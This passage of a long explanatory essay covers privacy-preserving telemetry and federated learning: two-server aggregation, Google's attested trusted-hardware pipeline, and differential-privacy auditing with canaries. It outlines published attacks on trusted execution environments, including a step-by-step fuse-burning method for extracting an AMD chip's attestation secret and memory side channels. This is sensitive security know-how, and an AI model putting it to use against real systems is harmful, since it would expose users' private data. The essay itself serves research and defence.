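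Hiding which phones take part also helps with rare events. Suppose a company wants to know which error codes occur on its phones, and most phones have no error. It would be efficient for phones with errors to report more often than the rest, but under ordinary aggregation the server could see which phones took part and guess that they had errors. If nobody can see who takes part, phones can report with unequal probabilities, and Talwar and colleagues find that this clearly improves accuracy for such sparse data.

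#### Valid inputs and genuine phones

Secret shares look random, so a dishonest phone could send an enormous number and ruin the total without anyone noticing. The proofs prevent this by letting the two servers confirm that a contribution follows a rule, for example that a list contains exactly one 1 or that an update's length is within a fixed bound, without learning anything else about it. If updates have length at most 1, k dishonest phones can move the total by at most k.

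This protection is weaker when phones add their own noise, because the rule has to accept any report that honest noise can produce. A limit on the number of ones, for example, would not stop the cheater described earlier, who fills an emoji report with as many ones as an honest report contains.

To single out one person, a malicious server would have to get that person's phone into the batch, keep all other honest phones out, and fill the rest with its own messages. The tokens make the last step hard, because a server with only a few real devices can send only a few messages. One organisation checks that a device is genuine without learning what the token is for, and another issues the token without learning which device asked for it. Publishing the recipes makes it harder to send one user a special version. The servers can also reject a batch if contributions arrive at more than twice the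 expected rate. At least half the batch then comes from real users, and their noise is enough that ε increases by a factor of only about √2.

A server might also write a recipe that matches only one phone, for example by asking for users of a rare language in a particular town. Talwar and colleagues propose restricting recipes to criteria that matched many phones in an earlier private count.

#### If the servers collude

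The design depends on at least one of the two servers being honest. If an attacker controls both, the only remaining protection comes from shuffling and sampling. Talwar and colleagues consider this reasonably strong for statistics and weaker for training, as the figures above for small cohorts suggest. Neither server keeps anything after a collection ends, so an attacker would have to break into both at about the same time.

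The data stay private if at least one of the two servers is honest, but either server can corrupt the total, so an accurate result requires both to be honest. Talwar and colleagues argue that operators have an incentive to compute the total correctly.

They also discuss running both servers in different parts of the same organisation, which they say prevents a single point of failure and makes a breach easier to detect. This guards against an intruder or a rogue employee but does little for users who distrust the company, because one chief executive or court order could compel both departments to cooperate. Using separate organisations would offer much more protection. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* extends the split to any number of servers, all of which would have to collude to read an update.

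Two-server systems are also less practical for large models, because phones and servers exchange more data as the number of weights grows. *PREAMBLE* (2025) reduces this data by having each phone send only a few blocks of weights. With random sampling, this needs only negligibly more noise than sending the whole update through Prio.

### What companies run today

Apple uses a two-server system to learn which kinds of photographs people take at well-known places. *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* describes statistics for 4.5 million combinations of place and category, which have helped choose key photos for Memories since iOS 16. The two servers, called the leader and the helper, each add the full amount of noise independently, so the guarantee holds even if one of them cheats. The noise in the total then has twice the variance it would have with a trusted curator, or about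 1.4 times the standard deviation. Under local DP, the variance would be larger by a factor that grows with the number of phones.

Apple has also trained a model this way on users' phones, to decide which app should handle a request to its virtual assistant, such as a request for music (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025, *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*). Phones add noise to their updates and encrypt them before sending. In a two-week test on about 15 million devices, the assistant asked users which app they meant 15.6% less often than before. Most of the gain came from more recent training data.

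In their simulations, with ε = 2, δ = 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 devices per round, the model reached 85.2% accuracy, against 85.6% for ordinary training. With 1,000 devices per round, it reached 83%. Ji and colleagues cite Prio as the basis of the platform Apple uses for statistics on the same data, but don't say who runs the servers.

For Apple Intelligence, Apple says the noisy answers arrive without an IP address or any identifier that could link them to an account, which resembles shuffling. If a million phones answered once each with ε₀ = 4, the bound above would give a central ε of 0.20. Apple has published neither figure, and users have to take its word for the anonymity.

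Other organisations also run two-server systems. *VDAF* (2023), a draft internet standard from the IETF, reports that Prio-type systems already supported hundreds of millions of users. Its examples are a Mozilla project and the analytics for Covid exposure notifications, which involved Google, Apple and the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG).

Divvi Up, a service run by ISRG, is the clearest current example of split servers. *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026) reports that Divvi Up has processed more than 4.5 billion reports in over three years, with peaks above 450 million in a week. Mozilla uses it to gather Firefox statistics that it would otherwise refuse to collect, because they could reveal which websites a person visits. Splitting a measurement takes a browser less than a millisecond. The system handles sums, counts and histograms.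 Its operators still have to decide how much noise to add to the totals.

Jones and Geoghegan say the hardest part was finding an independent organisation willing to run the second server, not the cryptography. ISRG now offers to run one server for anyone who runs the other. A Firefox user therefore relies on Mozilla and ISRG not to pool their shares. That is easier to believe than a single company's promise, since the two have separate staff and reputations to lose. But both are American, so one government could in principle order them to cooperate on future reports.

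## Trusted hardware: a server whose code can be checked

Split servers protect users as long as two organisations don't pool their records. Google's newest system instead divides trust between Google and the companies that make the system's processors. Daly and colleagues described it in September 2026. A central server again processes every phone's data and adds the noise once, but it runs inside hardware designed to prevent the server's operator from accessing the data. Before a phone sends anything, it can check which program will process the data.

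### How a processor proves what it runs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that hides its memory from the machine's operator and can prove which code it runs. Google uses two kinds, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. Each protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a larger one. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's data before it leaves the chip and blocks access by all other software on the server, including the hypervisor, the program that starts and stops virtual machines. The operator can switch the virtual machine off but should not be able to read its data.

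This secrecy would be no help if the operator could load a program that copies the data out. Remote attestation lets a phone check the program first:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software in it. Changing a single line of the software gives a completely different fingerprint.
2. The program inside creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one to itself.
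3. The processor signs the fingerprint and the public key together, using a secret built into the chip.
4. The phone checks the signature against certificates from AMD or Intel, and checks that the fingerprint belongs to software it accepts. It can then encrypt data that only this program can read.

A fingerprint is useful only to someone who can tell what software it belongs to, so Google publishes the source code, which anyone can compile to check that the fingerprints match. Google also enters the fingerprints in Rekor, a transparency log run by an independent nonprofit. The log is a public list that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone quietly change or remove old ones. Phones reject software whose fingerprint isn't in the log, so Google can't secretly give one user a different program from everyone else.

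### One phone's upload

Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, set out the design that Google later built. It depends on a key management service, a group of attested machines that hold the keys to all uploads and release them only to approved programs. A phone's data takes the following path:

1. Google writes a training program and publishes it in the log as part of an access policy. The policy contains the program's full text and the fingerprints of the software allowed to run it.
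2. The phone fetches the policy and the key service's public key. It checks that both the policy and the key service's software are in the log.
3. The phone encrypts its training data with a fresh random key, and encrypts that key with the key service's public key. This second step ties the key to the policy, so nobody can swap in another policy later. The phone uploads the result and has nothing more to do.
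4. Once enough uploads have arrived, Google starts the training program on a protected machine. The key service checks that machine's attestation against the policy and releases the keys only if they match.
5. This machine passes work to other protected machines after checking their attestations too. Together they decrypt the data, compute and clip an update for each phone in the round, add the updates up and add noise.
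6. The program releases the noised model. Each release has to go through the key service, which records how far the run has got.
7. The keys expire, which makes the stored uploads unreadable.

The example policy that Daly and colleagues publish caps ρ at 0.58, and the program stops if its own calculation exceeds the cap.

The record of releases prevents an operator from repeating a run to average away the noise. Suppose a program that releases a model every ten rounds crashes in round 206. It may restart from the state it saved after any round from 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one, because it would then release the round 200 model again. The operator can't get around this by wiping the record, because the key service stores the record and the keys together, so wiping the record would also destroy the keys.

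Fake phones are also much less of a threat than in distributed DP, because the program adds all the noise. A real update among 6,499 fake ones still gets the full amount of noise. The program can also use correlated noise, because the record of past noise stays in protected memory.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's first use of the key service, which was to compute statistics, including some on how people use generative AI.

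### Results for the keyboard models

Under the old system, a phone had to be available when the server was forming a cohort, and stay available until it had finished training. Daly and colleagues report that this excluded most of the available phones from training a Japanese language model. Over 38 days and 3,000 rounds, 35.5 million devices were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received work from the server, and 6.5 million received some but never completed it.

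The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Most of the available devices that sent nothing had no suitable data. Each run had 6,500 phones per round, or 19.5 million participations. The average contributing phone took part 2.3 times under the old system and 1.1 times under the new one.

For an English model, the comparison below covers 5,000 rounds with 6,500 phones each and a privacy budget of ρ = 0.232.

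| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most turns per phone | 8 | 3 |
| Minimum separation (rounds) | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed | 9.54 | 5.16 |

Under the old system, a phone could take part in training again after six days. Some phones took part often and others never did, and the privacy calculation has to cover the phone that took part most often. Under the new system, 11.8 million uploads had been collected before training began, so the program could use every upload once, which took about 1,800 rounds, before reusing any.

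### Why even spacing lowers the noise

With independent noise, ρ is k/(2σ²) for a phone that takes k turns, so going from eight turns to three would let the noise multiplier fall by a factor of √(8/3), or 1.63. In the table it falls by a factor of 1.85 because the turns are also spaced further apart, which matters when the noise is correlated across rounds.

In the earlier three-round example, where the server cancels half of the previous round's noise, traces of an update show up in later releases at a half, a quarter and so on of its strength. When a phone sends the same update in two consecutive rounds, the traces overlap:

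| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First update | 1 | ½ | ¼ | ⅛ |
| Second update | 0 | 1 | ½ | ¼ |
| Total | 1 | 1½ | ¾ | ⅜ |

The noise variance must be proportional to the sum of the squares of the totals, which over a long run comes to 4 for two consecutive updates. If the updates are ten rounds apart, the first has almost vanished when the second arrives, and the sum is only 2.67. Consecutive updates therefore need 50% more noise variance than well-separated ones.

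Wide spacing also allows a noise pattern that harms the model less. Daly and colleagues say that the noise multipliers therefore understate the improvement.

A third turn adds its full privacy loss as soon as one phone takes it, so they recommend ending a run just before any phone would need another turn. With 11.8 million uploads, a fourth turn would begin after about 5,450 rounds.

In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, the best model from the new system had ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the English model in use, recalculated for the same type of noise. At these values, an observer who accepts a 5% false alarm rate could detect a phone's participation at most 16% of the time with the new model, down from 30%. Typing speed and the rate at which people changed Gboard's suggestions stayed about the same. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

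The old system had already reached budgets of 0.24 and 0.25 for some models, so the new budget is not much smaller than the best earlier ones. The larger advance is that outsiders can now check the program that enforces the budget.

Google can see which encrypted uploads each round uses, so the guarantee gains nothing from random sampling. Hiding that information could shrink the privacy budget further. Daly and colleagues suggest shuffling the uploads verifiably, or having the program request more uploads than it uses, so that the operator can't tell which ones went into a round.

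### Typed text on Google's servers

In the new system, phones upload their training data, encrypted, instead of an update in each round. This is no longer federated learning in the usual sense, where the data stay on the phone. Google's researchers had already redefined the term in 2024 by whether people control what happens to their data, wherever the computation takes place. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) argued that moving the training to TEEs would allow federated learning of large language models, which are too big for phones to train.

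The largest model trained this way so far has 10 million parameters. Daly and colleagues used as few as 14 machines and expect that much larger models may need graphics processors inside the protected system and faster communication between machines.

The change makes a successful attack more damaging. An intruder in the old system could sometimes have reconstructed text from the updates. Someone who obtained the new system's keys could read what people typed, in as many as 17.8 million uploads in the Japanese case.

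Key expiry limits this danger, but Google calls it a best-effort protection. A TEE has no reliable clock, so the key service depends on the time that the operator supplies. Phones refuse to upload if that time is badly wrong, but Eichner and colleagues point out that an operator could slow the clock after the uploads arrive and keep the keys valid for longer than promised. The limit on how often a program may use the data would still hold.

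Meta's federated learning system, *Papaya* (2021), uses TEEs but trains on the phone. Phones send updates whenever they finish, without waiting for a round. Each phone hides its update under random masks and sends the TEE an encrypted seed for recreating the masks. Breaking Meta's hardware would therefore expose at most the updates, not the text the phones trained on. But according to Eichner and colleagues, who work for a competitor, outsiders can't verify what Papaya's server does.

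### Watching the memory from outside

A trusted execution environment (TEE) encrypts a program's memory but doesn't hide which parts of it the program uses. An operator who controls the hypervisor can track this activity in 4-kilobyte blocks, and in 64-byte blocks through the processor's cache. Such indirect clues are called side channels. According to *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025), AMD, Intel and Arm leave software developers to deal with these two side channels.

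Most of that team work at Google, and one of the programs they examined was Google's code for finding new words that Gboard users type. The program keeps a table with a row for each distinct word, adds noise to every count, and publishes only words whose noised count passes a threshold. A word not already in the table adds a row, so the program runs one more step, which an observer can see in the memory activity.

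In a simplified version that counts web addresses, the attacker submits 99 copies of one address and then lets in the victim's report. A classifier trained on the memory activity could tell every time whether the victim had reported the same address. The published counts would still satisfy differential privacy, because the leak comes from memory activity during the computation.

Zhang and colleagues tried adding a random number of dummy rows, about 200 on average for ε = 0.1. This hid the victim while the program was adding noise, but not while it was counting the reports.

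In another test, the victim's address came from a list of 1,000 popular websites. The attack could always tell whether the address belonged to one of 301 sites that often hint at a user's language or location, and it identified the exact site much more often than guessing would. In practice, the operator has to steer the victim's report to a machine it is watching, which is harder if an outside organisation relays the reports.

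These tests covered counting, not model training. But a keyboard model typically looks up a row of numbers for each word it processes, and the row's location depends on the word. Unless the program disguises these lookups, an operator watching the memory could learn something about the text. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that Google's analytics system, which uses the same key service, does not yet protect against side channels. Intel's chips need the same scrutiny, and *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) analyses side channels in TDX.

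### Forging the proof

Attestation fails if someone extracts the secret key a chip uses to sign its reports. An operator with that key could run any program on an unprotected machine and send phones a valid signature for the approved program.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, did this to the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, using only software. Each chip stores a secret of 256 bits in fuses, tiny links that can be burnt to turn a 0 into a 1 but never back. The chip blocks software from reading the fuses, but Shen and Qin found that it doesn't stop software from burning them. After exploiting an older flaw to run their own code on the chip's security processor, they could recover the secret as follows:

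1. Burn one fuse and restart the machine.
2. Check whether the key that the chip derives from its secret has changed.
3. If it has, the bit was a 0. If it hasn't, the bit was already a 1.
4. Repeat for all 256 bits.

AMD designed the signing keys so that someone who broke an old version of the firmware could not pass it off as a newer one. With the root secret, Shen and Qin can forge a report for any version, so requiring up-to-date firmware doesn't prevent the forgery. They reported the two parts of the attack to AMD in January and April 2026.

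Other attacks need physical access. SecurityWeek reported that in TEE.fail, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed a device between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted keys from Intel's and AMD's systems, including, in some cases, the attestation keys of fully updated machines. The Hacker News (2025) reported that they could also use the stolen keys to bypass the protection on Nvidia's graphics processors, the kind of hardware larger models may need.

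Eichner and colleagues leave physical attacks out of their threat model because these take great skill and have no known remedy. But Google runs its own data centres, so it has physical access to the hardware that is meant to keep it out. In 2019, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* described building a TEE that reliably resists exploits as an open challenge, and it remains one.

### Who has to be trusted now

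Eichner and colleagues describe their system as dividing trust between the chip maker and everyone else involved in running it. A user's data are exposed only if the hardware fails and someone with access exploits the failure. This is much safer than ordinary central DP, where access alone is enough. Like the two-server systems, it assumes that the parties, here Google and either AMD or Intel, don't collude.

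Users also depend on people who read the log. A phone checks that a program is in the log and that Google has endorsed it, but not that anyone outside Google has found it sound. A program with a faulty noise calculation would pass both checks, and the log only gives outsiders a chance to notice the fault. Phones could require an independent auditor's signature before uploading. Eichner and colleagues' design allows this, but they wrote in their 2025 revision that Google's production system did not use it.

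Some of the program may also stay secret. Google can load a private function that prepares each user's data, as long as the public code runs it on one user at a time and clears its memory between users. The formal guarantee of differential privacy holds whatever a user's data are, so the function can't weaken it. But the function could leak data through a side channel, and outsiders can't read its code to check.

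Trusted hardware faces the same objection as local DP, that the operator also writes the phone's software. Google's app checks the server, and a dishonest version could skip the checks. Google publishes the checking code, but Eichner and colleagues note that the apps containing it may be proprietary and that other people may be unable to rebuild them exactly.

### Does this refute the argument against curators?

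The earlier argument was that no company with hundreds of millions of users can be a curator they all have reason to trust, and that only noise added on the phone protects them. Google's design also treats the company that runs the server as a possible attacker. But its phones add no noise, and the guarantee still protects users from the operator as long as the hardware is secure, which weakens the claim that only noise on the phone can protect them.

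Trusted hardware protects users against some failures better than others. If a court ordered Google to hand over last year's uploads, it would get encrypted files whose keys had expired. An employee with administrator access would find only encrypted data, unless they used one of the attacks above. A new owner or a government could still order Google to train without noise, as the Commerce Department ordered the Census Bureau to publish without it. Google would then have to put the new program in the public log, since phones would otherwise refuse to upload, or ship an app that didn't check. Either change would leave evidence outside the company, whereas nobody outside could have seen the old server stop adding noise.

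The design is weakest if Google itself decides to cheat, because Google owns the machines and employs some of the people who know best how to attack them. Adding cryptography as a second layer would help. In the one-message protocol that Gascón and Raykova describe, even the protected memory never holds an individual's data. But that protocol only adds numbers, and a program that computes updates on the server has to read the text. Google could use the second layer for training if phones computed their own updates again, but it would then be limited to models that a phone can train.

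## Auditing under each model: checking the privacy claim and checking the AI model

An audit can check whether a system on people's phones protects privacy as strongly as the company claims. It can also use data from the phones to check whether an AI model works properly for its users. Local DP makes the privacy claim much easier to check, because the code that adds the noise runs on devices outsiders can take apart. But it makes the AI model harder to check, because the noise hides small differences between groups of users.

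### Apple's privacy budget from the outside

When Apple announced in June 2016 that it would collect data under local DP, it didn't publish an ε. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked out ε by decompiling the software on a Mac, watching it run, changing its settings files to see the effect, and reading the reports it prepared for Apple.

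Every report had an ε of 1 or 2. Another setting controlled how many reports of each type the computer could send per day.

| Type of data | ε per report | Reports allowed per day | ε per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links that open a page inside an app | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lookup hints in Notes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

Macs did not yet send the app links, so their real limit was 6 a day. On iPhones running iOS 10.1.1, which allowed one new word a day instead of two, it was 14. The software set no lifetime limit. It topped up the allowance every day and carried over any unused amount.

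Each report also carried a label that the noise didn't cover, such as the one for the Russian emoji keyboard, so Apple could see which feature the person used and in which language.

Apple could change these settings in any update. Tang and colleagues found that in a test version of iOS 11, the permitted daily privacy loss rose by at least 29, mostly because a phone could send ten emoji reports at ε = 2 instead of one at ε = 1. They confirmed that the running code flipped its random coin with the right probability for the stated ε, but found it difficult to check the algorithms fully without the source code.

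Wired's *How One of Apple's Key Privacy Safeguards Falls Short* (2017) reports that Apple strongly disputed the researchers' ε values and pointed out that users had to opt in. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, gave Wired an example of what an ε of 14 allows. If a phone reported every day whether its owner had a one-in-a-million medical condition, one report could raise the company's estimate of the chance that the owner had it from one in a million to about 50%, and a second could make the company virtually certain.

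Apple did not publish the per-report values given earlier until December 2017. Before then, its only public comments on the budget were that it limited the number of reports, attached no identifiers and periodically deleted the data. The daily total therefore matters only if Apple breaks its promise not to link one person's reports.

### Measuring the noise of a local protocol

An auditor can also test a local protocol by running it many times. Arcolezi and Gambs (2023), in *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols*, did this for eight common protocols:

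1. They gave the protocol one value, such as a certain emoji, a million times, and then a different value a million times.
2. After each report, an attack guessed which value had produced it.
3. They counted how often the attack named the first value when this was right (the true positive rate, TPR) and when the second value was the true one (the false positive rate, FPR).

Since DP limits how far apart the two rates can be, the result gives a minimum for ε:

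ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

At an official ε of 2, Arcolezi and Gambs measured an ε of almost exactly 2 for plain randomised response and at least half the official value for most of the other protocols. For one protocol that hashes each answer down to a single bit, the measured ε never exceeded 1, however large the official ε, and it stayed below 1 even when they turned the noise off completely.

They suggest that hashing may add privacy that the formal ε doesn't count, but the result without noise shows why this needs caution. For any two emoji, a random one-bit hash gives different results at least half the time. When it does, a server that has narrowed the answer to those two would know which one it was. The attack in the test didn't narrow the answer this way and guessed among all the emoji that matched the bit, so it measured a small ε where the true one is infinite. The same caution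 applies to *KV-Auditor* (2025), which measured an ε of less than 0.01 for local protocols with an official ε of 0.1.

High measurements are more informative. When a phone sent 250 or more reports about the same value at ε = 0.75 or above, the attack almost never made a mistake on most protocols, and the measurement reached 12.0, the highest value possible with a million trials.

Arcolezi and Gambs also found a bug in a software package called pure-LDP. With one-hot encoding at ε = 1, a phone should send a 1 for its owner's emoji with probability 62% and a 1 for any other emoji with probability 38%. The package first put a 1 in each position, including the owner's, with probability 38%. It then put a 1 in the owner's position with probability 62%, but did not clear a 1 that was already there, so that position held a 1 about 76% of the time. By the protocol's formulas, the real ε was 1.68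 instead of 1. The real ε was 1.23 at a claimed 0.25 and 4.14 at a claimed 4, where the difference is easy to miss. The developers fixed the bug once they heard about it.

### Turning canaries into a lower bound

Outsiders can't run a company's server a million times, or read its code unless the company publishes it. Auditors of central DP therefore test what comes out of the training. They plant a canary, an artificial record or client, and try to tell from the finished model whether the canary was in the training data. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) sets out the usual procedure:

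1. Toss a coin before each training run to decide whether to include the canary.
2. Give each finished model a score for how likely it is that the canary was included.
3. After many runs, flag the models with high scores, and count the correct detections and the false alarms.
4. Allow for chance in both counts, and convert them into a minimum for ε.

Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without, and flags 300 of the first group and 50 of the second. The detection rate is 30% and the false alarm rate is 5%, a ratio of 6, so the estimate of ε is ln 6, or about 1.8. Part of that gap may be luck, so the auditor computes standard 95% confidence intervals (Clopper–Pearson), which give a detection rate of at least 27.2% and a false alarm rate of at most 6.5%. The ratio is then at least about 4.2, so ε is at least about 1.4, ignoring δ.

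If the developer had claimed ε = 1, this would be strong evidence of a violation, as *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) explains, and a violation means that either the proof or the code is wrong. If the developer had claimed ε = 4, the audit would have found nothing wrong, though a stronger attack might get more detections and refute that claim too.

Counting detections also can't show a large ε without a huge number of trials. Arcolezi and Gambs calculate that even an attack that is right in all of 10,000 trials with each value proves only that ε is at least 7.42, at 99% confidence. Proving an ε of 20 would take about three billion perfect trials. An audit with 10,000 trials per value therefore can't tell a system with ε = 20 from one with no protection.

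### Auditing in a single training run

Federated training can take days or weeks, so nobody will repeat it 2,000 times for an audit. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, use many canaries in one run instead. The auditor tosses a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model once, and then guesses the result of each toss. The auditor may also pass on the unclear ones. If training satisfies ε-DP, each guess is right with probability at most

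e^ε / (e^ε + 1),

which is also the probability that a phone using randomised response sends its true answer. At ε = 1 this is 73.1%, so an auditor who guesses 1,000 tosses should get at most about 731 right on average, and more than 755 less than one time in twenty. An auditor who gets 800 right can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least 1.25.

Steinke and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with a proven ε of at most 4 and found that ε was at least 1.8. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

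Part of the gap between 1.8 and 4 comes from the method, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) describes as loose. The method uses the limit on correct guesses for randomised response, but Gaussian noise with the same ε allows far fewer. For example, a noise multiplier of 4.22 gives ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶, but even the best possible attack then guesses a single canary correctly only 55% of the time, which would give an estimated ε of 0.19. Letting the attack skip unclear cases helps, but according to *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) the method stays loose for Gaussian noise even with carefully chosen settings.

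Later work has closed some of this gap. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, account for the whole trade-off between false alarms and missed detections, and report measurements that match the proven guarantee for several algorithms. Canaries in the same run can interfere with one another, which makes each one harder to detect. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, design canaries that stay easy to detect, with up to a hundred times less computing than earlier methods. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) audits protection for a whole user in Private Evolution, where private data are used to vote on synthetic examples, much as Apple's phones vote on synthetic emails. The audit allows for canary users who take part only some of the time, as real phones do.

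#### Canary clients in federated training

*One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) describes a single-run audit for federated training, where the auditor can't see the phones' data. Each canary client sends its own random update, scaled to the clipping bound, and repeats it every time. In a model with millions of weights, a random direction is almost exactly at right angles to every other update. The auditor can therefore measure each canary's influence on the finished model as the cosine of the angle between the canary's update and the model.

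In theory, this cosine follows a bell curve around zero for canaries left out of training, with standard deviation 1/√d, or about 0.0005 for 4.1 million weights. The auditor fits a second bell curve to the measured cosines of the canaries used in training. The further apart the two curves are, the larger the estimated ε.

Andrew and colleagues added 1,000 canaries to 341,000 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and trained a next-word prediction model, with each user taking part once. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

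| Noise multiplier | Proven ε | Estimated ε, attacker sees every round | Estimated ε, attacker sees only the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No guarantee | 45,800 | 4.6 |
| 0.05 | 300 | 382 | 2.0 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 89 | 1.2 |
| 0.23 | 30 | 2.7 | 0.6 |

The final model alone reveals much less than the proven ε allows, which fits engineers' experience that a little noise prevents most memorization. This result applies less well to training on phones, because participants receive the model during training and an attacker who controls several phones could collect many versions of it.

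One estimate, 382, is higher than the proven maximum of 300, so it can't be the true value. Andrew and colleagues stress that their estimates are not formal bounds. A low estimate is evidence that this attack fails, and they argue that the attack is strong because its estimates come close to the proven values when there is little noise. The estimate rose sharply when each canary took part up to eight times, which supports the limits on participation that Google uses for its keyboard models.

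An operator could run this test by having a small fraction of phones send canaries in place of their own updates. The canaries would then follow the same irregular pattern of participation as other updates, which is hard to describe in a proof. In practice the company audits itself, because an outsider running the same test would need a large number of modified phones, and the server might reject those that fail its checks.

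#### The test on Smart Text Selection

Google ran a canary test on Smart Text Selection, the Android feature trained with distributed DP at an ε in the hundreds. Hartmann and Kairouz used a method called Secret Sharer, which ranks a planted canary among similar examples that were not in the training data. A model that has memorized the canary assigns it an unusually high probability, which places it near the top of the ranking. Training with even small amounts of noise more than doubled the rank metric for the relevant canaries, compared with training without noise.

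The test shows that the noise helped even though the formal guarantee was very weak. How much protection it gave depends on the canaries' ranks, which Hartmann and Kairouz don't give. If a canary moved from 10th to 25th place among a million candidates, the model would still have memorized it. They treat the result as a first step and say they want to use more noise.

### What a passed audit leaves open

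An audit can refute a claimed ε but can't prove one, because a proof has to cover every possible attack on every possible dataset, while an audit tries one attack on the canaries the auditor chose. Cyffers warns that measurements based only on known attacks are unlikely to stay valid as machine learning develops, and the hashing protocol shows that they can already be very wrong. An operator who reduced the noise because an audit had measured a small ε would be relying on nobody finding a better attack. If someone did, people whose data had already gone into a released model could not withdraw it.

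Canaries also test only the released model. A server that adds the right noise but secretly keeps a copy of every update would pass. Under central DP, these audits therefore can't check the most important promise to users, that the server won't keep their updates. Under local DP, checking the phone's code is enough to verify the guarantee for a single report. Google's trusted hardware falls between the two, because outsiders can check the server's program but not the processor that protects it.

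### Finding out whether an AI model fails some users more than others

Suppose a company wants to know whether its speech recognition works equally well for people with two accents. The true failure rates are 2% in one group and 2.5% in the other. Each phone reports whether a recent transcription failed.

Under local DP at ε = 1, the phone's random answers add a variance of 0.92 per report, as in the earlier examples. With a million reports from each group, this noise gives the difference between the two rates a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. The true gap of 0.5 points is 3.6 times the standard error after including ordinary sampling error, so the company would almost certainly notice it. With 10,000 reports per group, the standard error grows to 1.4 points, which is too large to detect the gap reliably.

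The table gives the size of the gap in standard errors, including sampling error. Two is the usual minimum for taking a difference seriously.

| Reports per group | Local, ε = 1 | Local, ε = 4 | Central, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 100,000 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 million | 3.6 | 17 | 24 |

The central noise makes almost no difference, because the curator adds an error of about 1.4 people to a count of 200 or more failures. Exact answers from 10,000 people per group would also give 2.4. Raising the local ε to 4 recovers much of the accuracy, but each phone then sends its true answer 98% of the time.

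The groups in a real audit are rarely the same size, and a small group is often the reason for the audit. If the company has a million reports from the larger group but only 10,000 from the smaller one, the gap is 0.5 standard errors under local DP at ε = 1 and 3.2 under central DP. Collecting more reports from the larger group would barely help, because nearly all the error comes from the smaller one.

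Auditing a small group is even harder if membership is secret, as in the earlier disease example. If the group consists of people with a speech impairment, every phone has to report whether its owner is in the group and had a failure. Suppose 10,000 of a million users are in the group. A failure rate of 2.5% means 250 failures, 50 more than at 2%. The noise from a million phones at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 960 people, so the audit couldn't detect the group's 250 failures, let alone the extra 50.

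A company that chose local DP to protect its users would therefore struggle to learn that its product fails a minority of them. The designs between local and central DP described in the last two sections would avoid most of this loss.

### Google's analysis of recordings

Many failures and uses of AI models also can't be described with a yes or no. Cheu and colleagues at Google built a text analysis system and used it to learn what people record with Recorder, an app that transcribes speech. Phones upload encrypted data under an access policy, as in the keyboard system described in the previous section. Inside the protected hardware, Google's open language model Gemma assigns each upload to a topic, and the program resets the model after each one. The program then limits how much each upload can add to the totals, and Google's analysts receive only noised counts for each topic.

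Cheu and colleagues ran a four-billion-parameter version of Gemma. They moved the classification to the server because the smaller models that fit on a phone classify text less well and put a heavy load on the device.

Like the private functions mentioned earlier, Gemma's instructions can't weaken the formal guarantee, so the policy that phones check doesn't have to include them. Even if an analyst wrote a prompt to look for a particular person's recording, the noise would hide whether the answer came from that person.

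#### Setting the limits without leaking

The program has to limit how many topics one upload may count towards. A low limit drops data and a high one requires more noise, but the analyst can't look at the data to choose. The program sets the limit by estimating, from a random sample of the uploads, the number of topics that 83% of uploads don't exceed. It uses the remaining uploads for the counts, so each upload incurs privacy loss in only one step.

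The percentile estimate itself needs noise, as Cheu and colleagues show with an attack. Suppose Alice's upload counts towards either one topic, "normal", or two, "normal" and "embarrassing". An attacker mixes it with 82 fake uploads that have one topic and 17 that have two. In order of size, Alice's upload is the 83rd of 100, so the exact 83rd percentile is 1 or 2 depending on her secret. Even if the program never released the percentile, it would add more noise with a limit of 2 than with a limit of 1, and an attacker who knew the fake uploads could detect the difference.

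#### What the system found, and what it guarantees

Cheu and colleagues publish a chart of the relative frequency of topics in Recorder transcripts. It describes how people use the app, not how often its AI makes mistakes. In principle, the same system could count failures by group, because it can run any query that sorts uploads into categories and adds them up. With central noise and 10,000 reports per group, it could find the gap in the accent example about as well as it could with exact answers.

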